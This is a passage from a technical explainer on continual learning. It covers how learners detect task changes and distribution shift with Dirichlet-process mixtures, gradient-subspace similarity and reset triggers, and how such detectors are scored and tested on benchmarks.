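where the concentration α is a positive number that controls how readily the model adds experts. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after the image of customers who prefer crowded tables but sometimes start a new one.

Let p_k(x) be the density that expert k assigns to example x, and let p₀(x) be the density under a fresh prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of expert k is proportional to n_k p_k(x), and that of a new expert is proportional to α p₀(x).

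Suppose the crossing software has a day expert that has received 700 images and predicts a darkness of N(0, 1), and a night expert that has received 300 and predicts N(3, 1). The fresh prior for mean darkness is N(0, 9), as before, so a new expert predicts N(0, 10), and α is 1. For an image with a darkness of 3, the three products are 700 × 0.0044 = 3.1 for day, 300 × 0.399 = 120 for night and 1 × 0.080 = 0.08 for a new expert. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row of this table:

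| Darkness of the image | Day | Night | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (an ordinary night) | 2.5% | 97.4% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 (dusk) | 70% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| −3 (unusually bright) | 97.5% | under 0.1% | 2.5% |
| −5 (extremely bright) | 2.8% | under 0.1% | 97.2% |

The first row is the return of an old task, which the run-length recursion cannot identify because it stores no description of earlier segments. At dusk, the image is shared between both experts, and neither has to be replaced by a new one.

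A single image with a darkness of −3 probably comes from an unusual day. If snow has fallen and the next images are equally bright, the program can evaluate them together, assuming they share one expert. The probability of a new expert is then 62% after two such images and 99% after three.

Unlike a constant hazard rate, the prior probability of a new expert falls as the stream grows. If the day and night experts had received 700,000 and 300,000 images, a single image with a darkness of −5 would give a new expert a probability of only 3%. The rule also doesn't use the order of the images, even though the next image usually comes from the same task as the last.

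### Experts made of neural networks

The calculation needs a likelihood for every expert, and an ordinary classifier supplies only p(y | x), the probability of a class given an image. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, therefore paired each classifier with a variational autoencoder, a network that estimates how probable an image is. In their system, CN-DPM, the weight of expert k for an image x with class label y is

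n_k p_k(y | x) p_k(x).

For a new expert, α replaces n_k, and the two probabilities come from networks with random initial weights. If the new expert has the largest weight, the program puts the example in a short-term memory and trains no existing expert on it. When the memory holds 500 or 1,000 examples, depending on the dataset, the stream pauses while the program trains a new expert on them. This protects the old experts from suspicious data without a separate alarm. The method assumes that the examples in the memory belong together, which might not be true if a few strange images arrived every day for a month.

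Lee and colleagues found that this almost eliminated forgetting within the experts. In a single pass through 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, the classifiers' average accuracy on their own tasks was 55.4% when each task ended and 55.2% at the end of the stream. But the autoencoders chose the right expert for only 31% of test images, so overall accuracy was 20.1%. That was still twice the 10.0% of a replay method with 1,000 stored examples, and close to the 20.5% of a network that saw the same data once in shuffled order.

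CN-DPM also recognised returning tasks. When the researchers repeated the whole task sequence ten times, the model grew from 524,000 to 616,000 parameters on Split MNIST and did not grow at all on two CIFAR streams.

A change in the labels alone is harder for this design. Suppose one expert has learned the city's old rule for electric bicycles from 9,000 images, and another has learned the new rule from 1,000. The images look the same under both rules, so the autoencoders cannot separate them, and the mixture gives the old rule 90% of the weight in every prediction. The program can use class labels to detect that it needs a second expert, but it has no label when it must choose between the two. Favouring the expert that fitted the most recent labelled batches would solve this problem.

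#### The prior as a threshold

In principle, α expresses how many experts to expect, but with neural networks it works more like a threshold. Lee and colleagues used log α = −400 on Split MNIST, which means that an example is assigned to a new expert only if the untrained networks give it a log-likelihood at least 400 + log n_k nats higher than an existing expert does. Even for an expert with 12,000 examples, log n_k is only 9.4, so the counts hardly matter. They also chose α so that CN-DPM created as many classification experts as there were tasks. This gives the learner some information about the tasks, although they argue that a value tuned on early tasks should suit later ones if the tasks differ by similar amounts.

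Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks*. Each of their experts is a set of initial weights from which a network can learn a small task in a few gradient steps. For each task, the program takes these steps from every expert's weights and compares the resulting losses. The losses were so much larger than the logarithms of the assignment counts that the standard rule could not add experts properly. Jerfel and colleagues multiplied the count term by an adjustable coefficient, counted only recent assignments and required a new expert to pass a separate threshold.

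With these changes, the method added an expert at iteration 4,000, when the data switched from polynomial curves to sine waves, and another shortly after iteration 7,000, when they switched to sawtooth waves. After adding an expert, it could freeze the old ones for a while to give the new one time to specialise. In a test on photographs with blur, night and pencil filters, the freeze lasted 1,000 iterations in one version and a full training phase of 7,500 in another. The longer freeze relied on knowing how long each phase would last, so Jerfel and colleagues call that version "task-aware". Both versions ended with higher accuracy on the first two filters than mixtures with a fixed number of experts, although the fixed mixtures did better on each filter during training on that filter.

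#### Learning without any labels

*Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Rao, Visin and colleagues, 2019) presents CURL, a system developed at DeepMind that needs neither class labels nor task labels. If the model gives an image a likelihood below a set threshold, CURL puts the image in a buffer. When the buffer is full, CURL adds a new component to the model, which starts as a copy of the existing component that best explains the buffered images.

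Each component has only about 10,000 parameters of its own, while all of them share 2.5 million. This saves memory, but new data can overwrite the shared part. CURL therefore keeps a snapshot of the whole model and trains on images that the snapshot generates. The choice of when to take the snapshot resembles the choice of a checkpoint, and Rao and colleagues measured its effect on a stream that introduced the ten MNIST digits one at a time:

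| When CURL took the snapshot | Components | Cluster accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At each true change of digit | 25 | 77.7% |
| Ten times as often | 38 | 49.1% |
| Before adding each component | 35 | 57.8% |
| Never (no generated images) | 56 | 45.4% |

Rao and colleagues write that taking a snapshot before adding each component largely recovers the performance lost by taking snapshots too often. But the figures show that it recovers only about 30% of the lost cluster accuracy, which is the accuracy after matching each component to its most common digit. CURL added far more components than there were digits, so it probably replaced many snapshots in the middle of a digit, and a snapshot is no longer useful if false alarms keep overwriting it.

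The number of components also varied with the threshold, from 12 to 71. *Deep Bayesian Unsupervised Lifelong Learning* (2021) criticises CURL for creating too many clusters and replaces its threshold with a Bayesian prior that allows unlimited growth. Experience with CN-DPM suggests that such a prior may need just as much tuning.

*VariGrow* (2022) uses an energy-based novelty score instead of a full comparison of likelihoods. If the score is high, the system adds an expert. Otherwise, it assigns the example to the expert with the lowest score. The system receives no task information in training or testing, but its accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks was sometimes competitive with that of methods that receive it.

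### Returning environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so there are no class labels to monitor. Wang, Chen and Dong (2020), in *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference*, applied the Dirichlet process to an agent whose environment changes. Their method, LLIRL, keeps a library of policies, each paired with a model of an environment. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the model predicts the reward or the next state.

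Suppose a robot has learned to walk on tiles and then on carpet, and is now back on tiles. LLIRL compares how well each environment model predicts the robot's recent experience, with the Chinese restaurant process as the prior. If the tile model is the most probable, the robot starts from its old tile policy, improves it and stores it again. If no existing model fits, LLIRL adds a new environment model and policy. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, it grouped returning environments correctly and outperformed earlier methods.

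The separate environment model is useful because a policy gives no likelihood. Low reward could mean either that the floor has changed or that the policy is still poor. However, LLIRL assumes that the environment stays fixed within each time period, so it infers which environment the agent is in but does not look for changes partway through a period.

### FiUni

FiUni, Han and colleagues' method for large language models, compares the directions in which a batch would change a model instead of comparing likelihoods. It uses the result to detect a distribution shift and to decide which weights to train.

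For each window of data, usually one batch of 32 examples, FiUni does the following:

1. It runs the examples forwards and backwards through the frozen pretrained model. At selected layers, it records the input x to the layer and the gradient δ of the loss with respect to the layer's output.
2. It averages the matrices xxᵀ and δδᵀ over the examples. The gradient for the layer's weights is δxᵀ, so the two averages together approximate the layer's Fisher information.
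3. It finds the r leading eigenvectors of each average, which are the directions with the most variation around zero. These form the columns of two matrices, V for the inputs and U for the gradients.
4. It compares U and V with each stored pair U_k and V_k:

s = ½ (‖UᵀU_k‖² / r + ‖VᵀV_k‖² / r).

The similarity s is 1 if the two windows' directions span the same space and 0 if every direction in one window is at right angles to every direction in the other. If the windows shared one of their two directions and the other two were at right angles, s would be 0.5. FiUni computes the gradients from the training loss, so it needs class labels or other target answers, but no task labels.

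The highest similarity to any stored pair determines the response. In a demonstration on the language model T5-base, FiUni used these thresholds:

- At 0.85 or above, it reuses the stored subspace and continues to train its weights.
- Below 0.65, it creates a new subspace from the current directions.
- In between, it expands the most similar subspace with directions that the subspace lacks.

FiUni reuses or creates a subspace only after two consecutive windows meet the same condition. It also waits a set number of steps between expansions and between new subspaces. It does not restore a checkpoint, so if training continues while FiUni waits for the second window, the first window of new data may alter an old subspace.

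Each subspace adds a term U_k R_k V_kᵀ to the pretrained weight matrix, and training changes only the small core matrix R_k. A core for 32 directions has 1,024 trainable numbers, while an ordinary adapter of the same rank for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 65,536. All the terms are active at once, so FiUni avoids CN-DPM's main weakness, which was having to choose an expert at test time. However, a new subspace can overlap considerably with an old one, and training its core then also changes the answers on old tasks.

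#### Accuracy without task boundaries

Han and colleagues compared FiUni with methods that know the task boundaries, on the stream of 15 text tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the stream, for three different task orders:

| Method | Told the boundaries | T5-Large | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiUni | No | 68.3% | 76.0% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles | Yes | 67.9% | 66.8% |
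| SpaRTA, which separates shared and task-specific updates | Yes | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| ELLA, which encourages sharing between related tasks | Yes | not reported | 74.2% |
| SpaRTA with replay | Yes | 74.3% | 73.4% |

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, FiUni beat every other method, including those that use replay. On T5-Large, it scored lower than SpaRTA, and lower than O-LoRA on two of the three task orders. Han and colleagues think that T5-Large's smaller internal dimension leaves too little room for new subspaces late in a long stream. FiUni trained far fewer parameters (3.6 million on one order, compared with 35.4 million for O-LoRA and 44.2 million for SpaRTA).

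These runs used different thresholds from the demonstration, with a lower threshold of 0.5 for T5-Large and 0.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and an upper one of about 0.7. The waiting times also varied between benchmarks, so FiUni still needs some tuning. The comparison does not include a version of FiUni that receives the true boundaries or adds subspaces at fixed intervals. The results show that the whole system works well without being given the boundaries, but not how much of its accuracy comes from detecting changes.

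#### Disagreement with the dataset boundaries

FiUni's decisions often do not follow the boundaries between datasets. In the demonstration, it created new subspaces when the stream moved from CB to WiC and from WiC to COPA, which are quite different language tasks. When the stream moved from MNLI to CB, which both involve judging whether one statement follows from another, it only expanded the existing subspace. It reused the Yelp subspace for Amazon reviews. With T5-Large, it expanded a subspace several times within DBpedia, which covers many topics. On the longer stream, it reused subspaces from earlier tasks for some DBpedia batches.

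Han and colleagues do not regard these differences as errors, because FiUni looks for "latent tasks", stretches of data that require similar changes to the model. Their view is reasonable for Yelp and Amazon, since boundaries between datasets depend partly on how researchers happened to collect the data. Both datasets involve predicting the sentiment of a review, so a learner that treats them as one task can use each to improve on the other.

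Decisions are better judged by whether they harm accuracy, because no decision can be wrong if a latent task is whatever the model treats as a task. Sharing a subspace is a mistake if a separate one would have preserved the old task better. Splitting is a mistake if it gains nothing and uses parameters or prevents useful sharing. Han and colleagues do not report the effect of individual decisions, so the disagreements could include both sensible choices and mistakes.

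FiUni's similarity formula can miss a change in the labels. Suppose the pretrained model gives each of two classes a probability of one half, and somebody then swaps the labels. The inputs stay the same and every gradient δ becomes −δ. Since (−δ)(−δ)ᵀ equals δδᵀ, the similarity between the old and new data is exactly 1. FiUni would therefore reuse the old subspace and train it on the opposite answers, even though it has the labels that reveal the change. A check on the loss would catch the swap.

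### What each mistake costs

A false alarm typically wastes a module or splits one task between two. A missed change lets new data alter the old module. Lee and colleagues' results for different values of α show how unequal these costs can be on Split MNIST, which has five tasks:

| log α | Average number of experts | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.0% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 524,000 |
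| 80 | 14.4 | 93.5% | 1,440,000 |

Having too few experts lowered accuracy by 39 points, while having almost three times as many as needed only used more memory. But extra experts may sometimes hurt accuracy too. In another run on Split MNIST, CN-DPM created seven experts and scored only 87.1%. Dividing the data among more experts also leaves each one with less to learn from and makes it harder to choose the right one.

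A program can often undo an unnecessary split. Lee and colleagues compare the likelihoods that two experts assign to the same examples and, if these are similar enough, remove the expert with fewer examples. In the run with seven experts, this left five experts and lowered accuracy by about one point.

A missed change is harder to repair, because the overwritten knowledge may be unrecoverable. It can also hide later changes. Suppose the day expert from the earlier example has received 700 day images, then is updated on 300 night images, so that its mean and variance fit all 1,000. Its prediction becomes N(0.9, 2.89), which gives a darkness of 3 a density of 0.109, compared with 0.080 under the fresh prior. Later night images will therefore never lead to a new expert. They will be assigned to the existing one, which describes neither day nor night well.

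A simple calculation shows how these costs should affect the response. If p is the probability of a new task, C_F the cost of an unnecessary module and C_M the cost of a missed change, adding a module has the lower expected cost when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If missing a change does ten times as much harm as adding an unnecessary module, the program should add a module once p, the probability that the distribution has changed, exceeds 9%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should wait until p exceeds 50%. The harm also changes over time, since the first unnecessary module takes little memory, but the thousandth could make the system too slow or too large to use.

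The program can use a different threshold for each step. Holding updates and keeping an extra checkpoint use few resources and are easy to reverse, so a weak signal is enough to justify them. Deleting the last checkpoint from before a suspected change cannot be undone, so the program should wait until later batches indicate that a change is very unlikely to have happened, or until it has safely stored the old knowledge elsewhere.

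## Testing a detector and asking whether it is needed

The harm done by false alarms and missed changes can guide the choice of a threshold only if researchers have measured how often each occurs. They usually do this on a test stream with known change points. A detector can score well on such a stream without helping the learner, so researchers also need to test the learner separately.

### Scoring the alarms

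Suppose a test stream contains 10 changes and a detector raises 9 alarms, 8 of which each match a different change. Precision is the share of alarms that match a change, here 8/9 or 0.89. Recall is the share of changes that have a matching alarm, here 8/10 or 0.80. The Jaccard index divides the matches by the number of distinct events, whether changes, alarms or both:

8 / (10 + 9 − 8) = 0.73.

The Jaccard index is never higher than precision or recall, and Titsias and colleagues call it the hardest of these scores. But it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed changes. On Permuted MNIST with batches of ten, their t-test baseline had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.34 and a Jaccard score of 0.30. Their Bayesian baseline, at its lowest cut-off, had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.91 and a Jaccard score of 0.42. A learner using the t-test would miss two thirds of the changes, while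 one using the Bayesian baseline would start about two modules for every real task. If extra modules only use memory and missed changes destroy knowledge, the Jaccard scores greatly understate the second learner's advantage.

Precision also depends on how often the data change. The detector from the earlier example has an average time to false alarm of 5,000 steps. If it catches every change, its precision is about 0.9 on the benchmark of ten 500-step tasks, but about 0.05 in a deployed system with one change every 100,000 steps. The time to false alarm is the same in both cases, so it is a better guide than precision to performance outside the benchmark.

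The average detection delay can also be misleading because it usually leaves out missed changes. If a detector finds eight easy changes after 10 steps each and two hard ones after 200 steps each, its average delay is 48 steps. A worse detector that finds the easy changes just as quickly but misses the hard ones has an average delay of 10 steps. One remedy is to give each missed change a delay equal to the length of its task. With 700-step tasks, the worse detector's average rises to 148 steps.

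### Tolerances and minimum gaps

Few detectors identify the exact step at which a change occurs, so researchers count an alarm as correct if it falls close enough to that step. Titsias and colleagues allowed 5 steps on either side. Yuan and colleagues also used a tolerance window for LargeMonitor but do not give its width.

A wider tolerance counts more chance alarms as detections. If changes are 700 steps apart, a tolerance of 5 steps on either side covers 11 of every 700 steps, so an alarm at a random time matches a change 1.6% of the time. A tolerance of 50 raises this to 14%, and a tolerance of 100 to 29%. A two-sided tolerance also accepts alarms from before the change. This makes sense for an estimate of when the change happened, which can be slightly early, but an alarm that sounds three steps before a change can't be a response to it.

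The right tolerance for delay depends on what the alarm is for. For example, if a buffer holds the latest 1,000 examples and the alarm is meant to save the old data in it, the alarm can come almost 1,000 examples late and still save some of that data.

Titsias and colleagues also made the two baselines wait at least 100 steps between alarms, because otherwise they raised many false alarms around changes they had already detected. If a detector raises five alarms after each of 10 changes, its precision is 0.2, because only one alarm can match each change. With the minimum gap, it raises one alarm per change and its precision is 1. The gap is fair if the extra alarms are repeats, but it also limits unrelated false alarms. With the gap, a broken detector that would otherwise raise an alarm at every step of a 7,000-step stream would raise only 70.

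The gap did no harm in these tests because every task lasted at least 500 steps. On a real stream, a second change could come 60 steps after the first, and the gap would block its alarm. A fairer test would include some tasks shorter than the gap and report results with and without it.

### Test streams

Many benchmarks join datasets end to end, which makes every change abrupt and often spaces the changes evenly. On a stream of 500-step tasks, a program that raised an alarm every 500 steps would get a perfect score without looking at the data. Titsias and colleagues avoided this by varying the length of their tasks, but their changes were still abrupt.

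In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a smoother stream called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). It applies two kinds of corruption, such as motion blur and noise, to each ImageNet photograph. One corruption grows weaker in small steps as the other grows stronger. The researchers chose the steps so that the accuracy of a standard, unadapted network stays roughly constant at 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the version. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual stream of joined corruptions.

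A Jaccard score is of little use on CCC, because no single step separates one corruption from the next. Researchers have to compare the accuracy of learners instead. Many detectors also rely on changes in difficulty, which CCC holds constant. A detector that tracked the error rate of a frozen network might register almost no change, even as blur turned into noise.

Yuan and colleagues describe Si-Blurry ("stochastic incremental blurry") streams as ones in which class proportions change at random, some classes appear in more than one task and there are no clear boundaries. The classes are therefore less informative about task changes. At the crossing, bicycles might make up 60% of the images in one task and 20% in the next, while scooters appear only in the second. A detector must respond to changed proportions as well as new classes. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the drop in similarity at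 a boundary was smaller on these streams than on streams with separate classes.

Other streams, such as the gas-sensor readings and electricity demand used to test the Bayesian learners, keep the data in the order it arrived. *When to Adapt* (2026) used 2,735 frames from a robot moving between indoor and outdoor parts of a university campus. These streams contain realistic gradual and recurring changes, but usually nobody knows the true change points.

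#### When a boundary is not a change

Using dates as boundaries does not solve this problem. Network traffic can be almost the same on two different days and can change substantially within one day, as Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo point out in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (July 2026), which presents a framework for turning existing datasets into continual-learning benchmarks.

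To check a proposed set of tasks, they train anomaly detectors on each task and test them on all the others. They remove a task if any of the following is true:

- No model can learn it.
- Models trained on more than two other tasks do nearly as well on it as the best specialist.
- Its own model does nearly as well as the specialists on more than two other tasks.
- Its pattern of results is almost the same as another task's.

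The check is repeated after each removal. Filtering reduced three network-traffic datasets, divided into tasks by day or part of a day, from 7 tasks to 1, from 10 to 3, and from 3 to 1.

The removed days may still have had different distributions. Some were removed because the models could not learn them, and two days can differ in ways that don't affect these models. A detector that monitors inputs could correctly raise an alarm at a boundary that the filter removes.

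False boundaries can make a good detector look bad. In the example with 10 changes and 9 alarms, suppose the two missed "changes" were dates on which nothing changed, and the unmatched alarm marked a real change in the middle of a day. The detector would then have found all nine real changes without a false alarm, and its Jaccard score should be 1 instead of 0.73.

Faber and colleagues also build tasks by clustering the data. These tasks are more distinct than calendar days, but their order is artificial, and the paper provides six orders. The order has a large effect. On one dataset, models trained on the tasks in sequence without protection averaged an ROC-AUC of 46.4% when the tasks ran from easy to hard, and 62.8% in the reverse order. (ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random anomaly above a random normal example, so guessing gives 50%.) A detector tested on only one order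 may therefore appear much more or less useful than it is.

### Learners that need no alarm

A learner can avoid the problem of finding boundaries by protecting its knowledge at every step. Zeno and colleagues' method, Bayesian gradient descent, does this by approximately applying Bayes' rule to every batch. Each weight has a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The learner samples several versions of the weights, θ_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i, where ε_i is standard normal noise, and calculates the gradient g_i for each version. With E as the average over the samples, the updates are

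μ_i ← μ_i − η σ_i² E[g_i],

σ_i ← σ_i √(1 + (½ σ_i E[g_i ε_i])²) − ½ σ_i² E[g_i ε_i].

The step size for each weight is ησ_i², so a weight barely moves when its uncertainty σ_i is small. If the loss curves upwards around a weight, the data constrain its value. E[g_i ε_i] is then positive and σ_i shrinks.

The two-weight model shows the effect. The loss is half the squared error, η is 0.5, and both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1. The first example, input (1, 1) with target 2, moves the means to (1, 1) and reduces both variances to 0.38. The second example, input (1, 0) with target 0, moves the first weight's mean only to 0.81, whereas an ordinary gradient step with the same η would move the weight to 0.5. The output for the first input therefore falls from 2 to 1.81 instead of 1.5, even though the learner received no alarm and saved no checkpoint.

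The protection slows new learning and wears off if the new task continues. After seven repeats of the second example, the first weight has fallen to 0.48, while ordinary gradient descent would have reduced it below 0.01. As the variances shrink, the learner can also become too confident to adapt, a problem Li and colleagues call catastrophic remembering.

#### Replay with reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of the whole stream without needing to know its length. For a buffer with N slots, the algorithm is one line:

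```
example t: if t <= N, fill slot t; else draw j from 1..t, and if j <= N, replace slot j
```

After t examples, each one has a probability of N/t of being in the buffer. When the next example arrives, it replaces any particular stored example with probability 1/(t + 1). An earlier example is therefore still in the buffer with probability

(N/t) × (1 − 1/(t + 1)) = N/(t + 1),

which is also the probability that the newest example enters.

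After a week at one image per second, a buffer of 1,000 images at the crossing would still contain about 143 from the first day, however many changes had occurred. If all the tasks are the same length, each gets about the same share of the buffer. The learner of Titsias and colleagues stores 100 examples from each detected task, which divides the buffer in nearly the same way. Detection therefore does little to improve the buffer's contents on a benchmark with tasks of equal length.

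When tasks are unequal in size, knowing the boundaries can help a learner keep examples of short tasks. In one of Faber and colleagues' benchmarks, the largest task supplies about 88% of the training data and the smallest has only 1,713 examples. A reservoir of 1,000 examples would hold about 880 from the largest task and about one from the smallest. Faber and colleagues' replay method limits how much of the buffer one task can fill. With this method, a variational autoencoder had an average ROC-AUC of 85.2%, compared with 74.5% when it trained on all the data so far. They attribute the lower score to the imbalance. Grouping similar examples might also preserve short tasks, without detecting any changes.

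### Resetting on a timer

The best-known challenge to elaborate methods for handling change comes from test-time adaptation, in which a trained classifier adjusts to new images during use without seeing any class labels. Many methods train the network to make more confident predictions, which also reinforces its mistakes. Over a long stream of images, the network can collapse, which Press and colleagues define as becoming less accurate than the same network without adaptation.

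The proposed method, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps and uses the training loss of an existing method, ETA, between resets. On CCC-Medium, the version with 17% initial accuracy, ETA's accuracy fell to 1.1% without resets and reached 38.9% with them. Averaged over all the benchmarks, RDumb scored 37.9%, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier method, EATA, which uses a penalty to keep the weights near their original values.

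The timing of resets mattered little unless they were very frequent. On a separate tuning stream, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with one every 125. ETA reaches its best accuracy within about 200 steps of starting on a new corruption and then declines more slowly, so a reset loses little accuracy.

A continual learner cannot copy this method directly, because a full reset would erase the skills it learned from the stream. RDumb can reset fully because its original weights already contain the skill it needs. The equivalent for a continual learner would be to save a checkpoint or start a new adapter at fixed intervals.

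#### Choosing when to reset

Later work triggers resets when a monitored signal changes, instead of on a timer. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also criticizes the timer itself, because accuracy drops sharply after every reset and somebody has to choose the interval. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) monitors a consistency loss and, when it spikes, reuses a combination of past checkpoints instead of the original weights. Reusing checkpoints is closer to what a continual learner needs because it preserves knowledge from earlier conditions. In *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026), resets triggered by changes in the predictions' entropy or KL divergence raised accuracy on CCC-Medium by two to three points over RDumb.

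Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, give the most detailed comparison. Their method, ASR, measures how concentrated the network's predictions are on a few classes. It triggers a reset when this concentration exceeds its running average. ASR resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is further above the average. The table shows average accuracy on CCC for three existing methods:

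| Base method | No added resets | Reset every 1,000 steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| EATA | 29.8% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| ROID | 34.3% | 35.1% | 38.8% |

ASR has other advantages besides its timing, including a penalty that helps restore important weights after a reset. When Lim and colleagues replaced only the trigger with a fixed interval, ROID's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.9% on the streams used for this test. When they kept the trigger but reset every layer, it fell to 35.4%, so preserving part of the network mattered at least as much as choosing when to reset. The fixed interval was 20,000, compared with 1,000 for RDumb, so this test may also have changed the number of resets.

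Regularly spaced changes can favour periodic resets. Lim and colleagues made a version of CCC in which each corruption lasted a random length of time. On the original hard version, with one ordering of the corruptions, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. On the irregular version, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

However, ASR's success is not clear evidence that detecting distribution shift helps. Its trigger responds to signs of collapse, which can appear long after a change. Lim and colleagues also found that lowering the threshold improved accuracy on one stream, even though it caused more false resets. The trigger may therefore help simply by making the learner reset more often.

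Results also depend on the base method. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that PeTTA beat periodic resets at every frequency tested, with RoTTA as the base method. In Lim and colleagues' tests on CCC, PeTTA scored 21.8%, well below ETA, EATA and ROID with periodic resets. Comparing triggers therefore requires keeping the rest of the learner the same.

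### A test that isolates the value of detection

A fair experiment would run the same learner five times on each stream and change only the steps at which it responds to an alarm. The accuracies here are invented to show how to read the results:

| Source of the alarms | Final accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|
| No alarms | 60% |
| Random times, at the detector's rate | 66% |
| Regular intervals, at the detector's rate | 67% |
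| The detector | 68% |
| True boundaries | 71% |

If the experiment compared the detector only with no alarms, detection would appear to add eight points. But random alarms add six, so most of the gain comes from the response to an alarm, such as extra training or a new adapter. The detector's timing adds only one or two points. Using the true boundaries adds three more, which suggests that a better detector could still help. Even higher scores may be possible, since the best time to save a checkpoint or add a module may not be at a boundary.

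The details of the experiment matter:

1. Set the detector's threshold on separate data, without using the test stream's boundaries.
2. Run the detector first and count its alarms. For the random version, shuffle the gaps between them, which preserves their number and any tendency to come in bursts.
3. Give every alarm the same response, including the same number of extra training updates and the same use of memory.
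4. Use streams with irregular, gradual and recurring changes, and include long stable stretches. On evenly spaced tasks, a timer with the right interval can reproduce the true boundaries.
5. Repeat the experiment with different data orders. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of two points across runs, detecting a true difference of one point takes about 42 runs for a 90% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. Five runs would reliably reveal only a difference of about three points.

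Published studies include only some of these versions. In their main comparisons, the systems discussed so far provide the following:

| System | True boundaries | Detector or trigger | Random alarms | Regular intervals | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aljundi and colleagues' plateau rule | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Online-LoRA | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| LargeMonitor | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
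| FiUni | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CURL | Yes | Yes | No | Ten times as often as the true changes | Yes |
| MOCA | Yes | Yes | No | Fixed windows of recent data | No |
| Variational beam search | No | Yes | No | Forgetting at every step | Yes |
| RDumb | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ASR | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Titsias and colleagues are missing from the table because they did not report the learner's accuracy, which leaves open whether it needed the alarms.

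Because versions are missing for the first four systems, we cannot tell how much of their accuracy comes from the timing of the alarms. Constant forgetting did about as well as beam search on image streams, which suggests that detection added little there.

CURL provides the strongest sign that timing can matter to a continual learner. Its cluster accuracy was 20 points higher with a snapshot at each true change than with one before each new component. But the two versions differed in the number of snapshots as well as their timing. A version with snapshots at regular intervals, as frequent as the true changes, would show how much of this gap came from knowing the boundaries.

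*When to Adapt* comes closest to a comparison at equal rates. Its detector triggered roughly as many adaptations as a timer did, and gave more accurate image segmentation, which labels each part of a scene. The system adapted only 0.8% of the time and scored 1.4 points below SemLA, which adapts much more often. But it adapts without training, so the results do not show whether well-timed alarms prevent forgetting. Finding out would require comparing the detector with both the random and the periodic alarms on a learner that trains continuously, then testing the learner on the old tasks.
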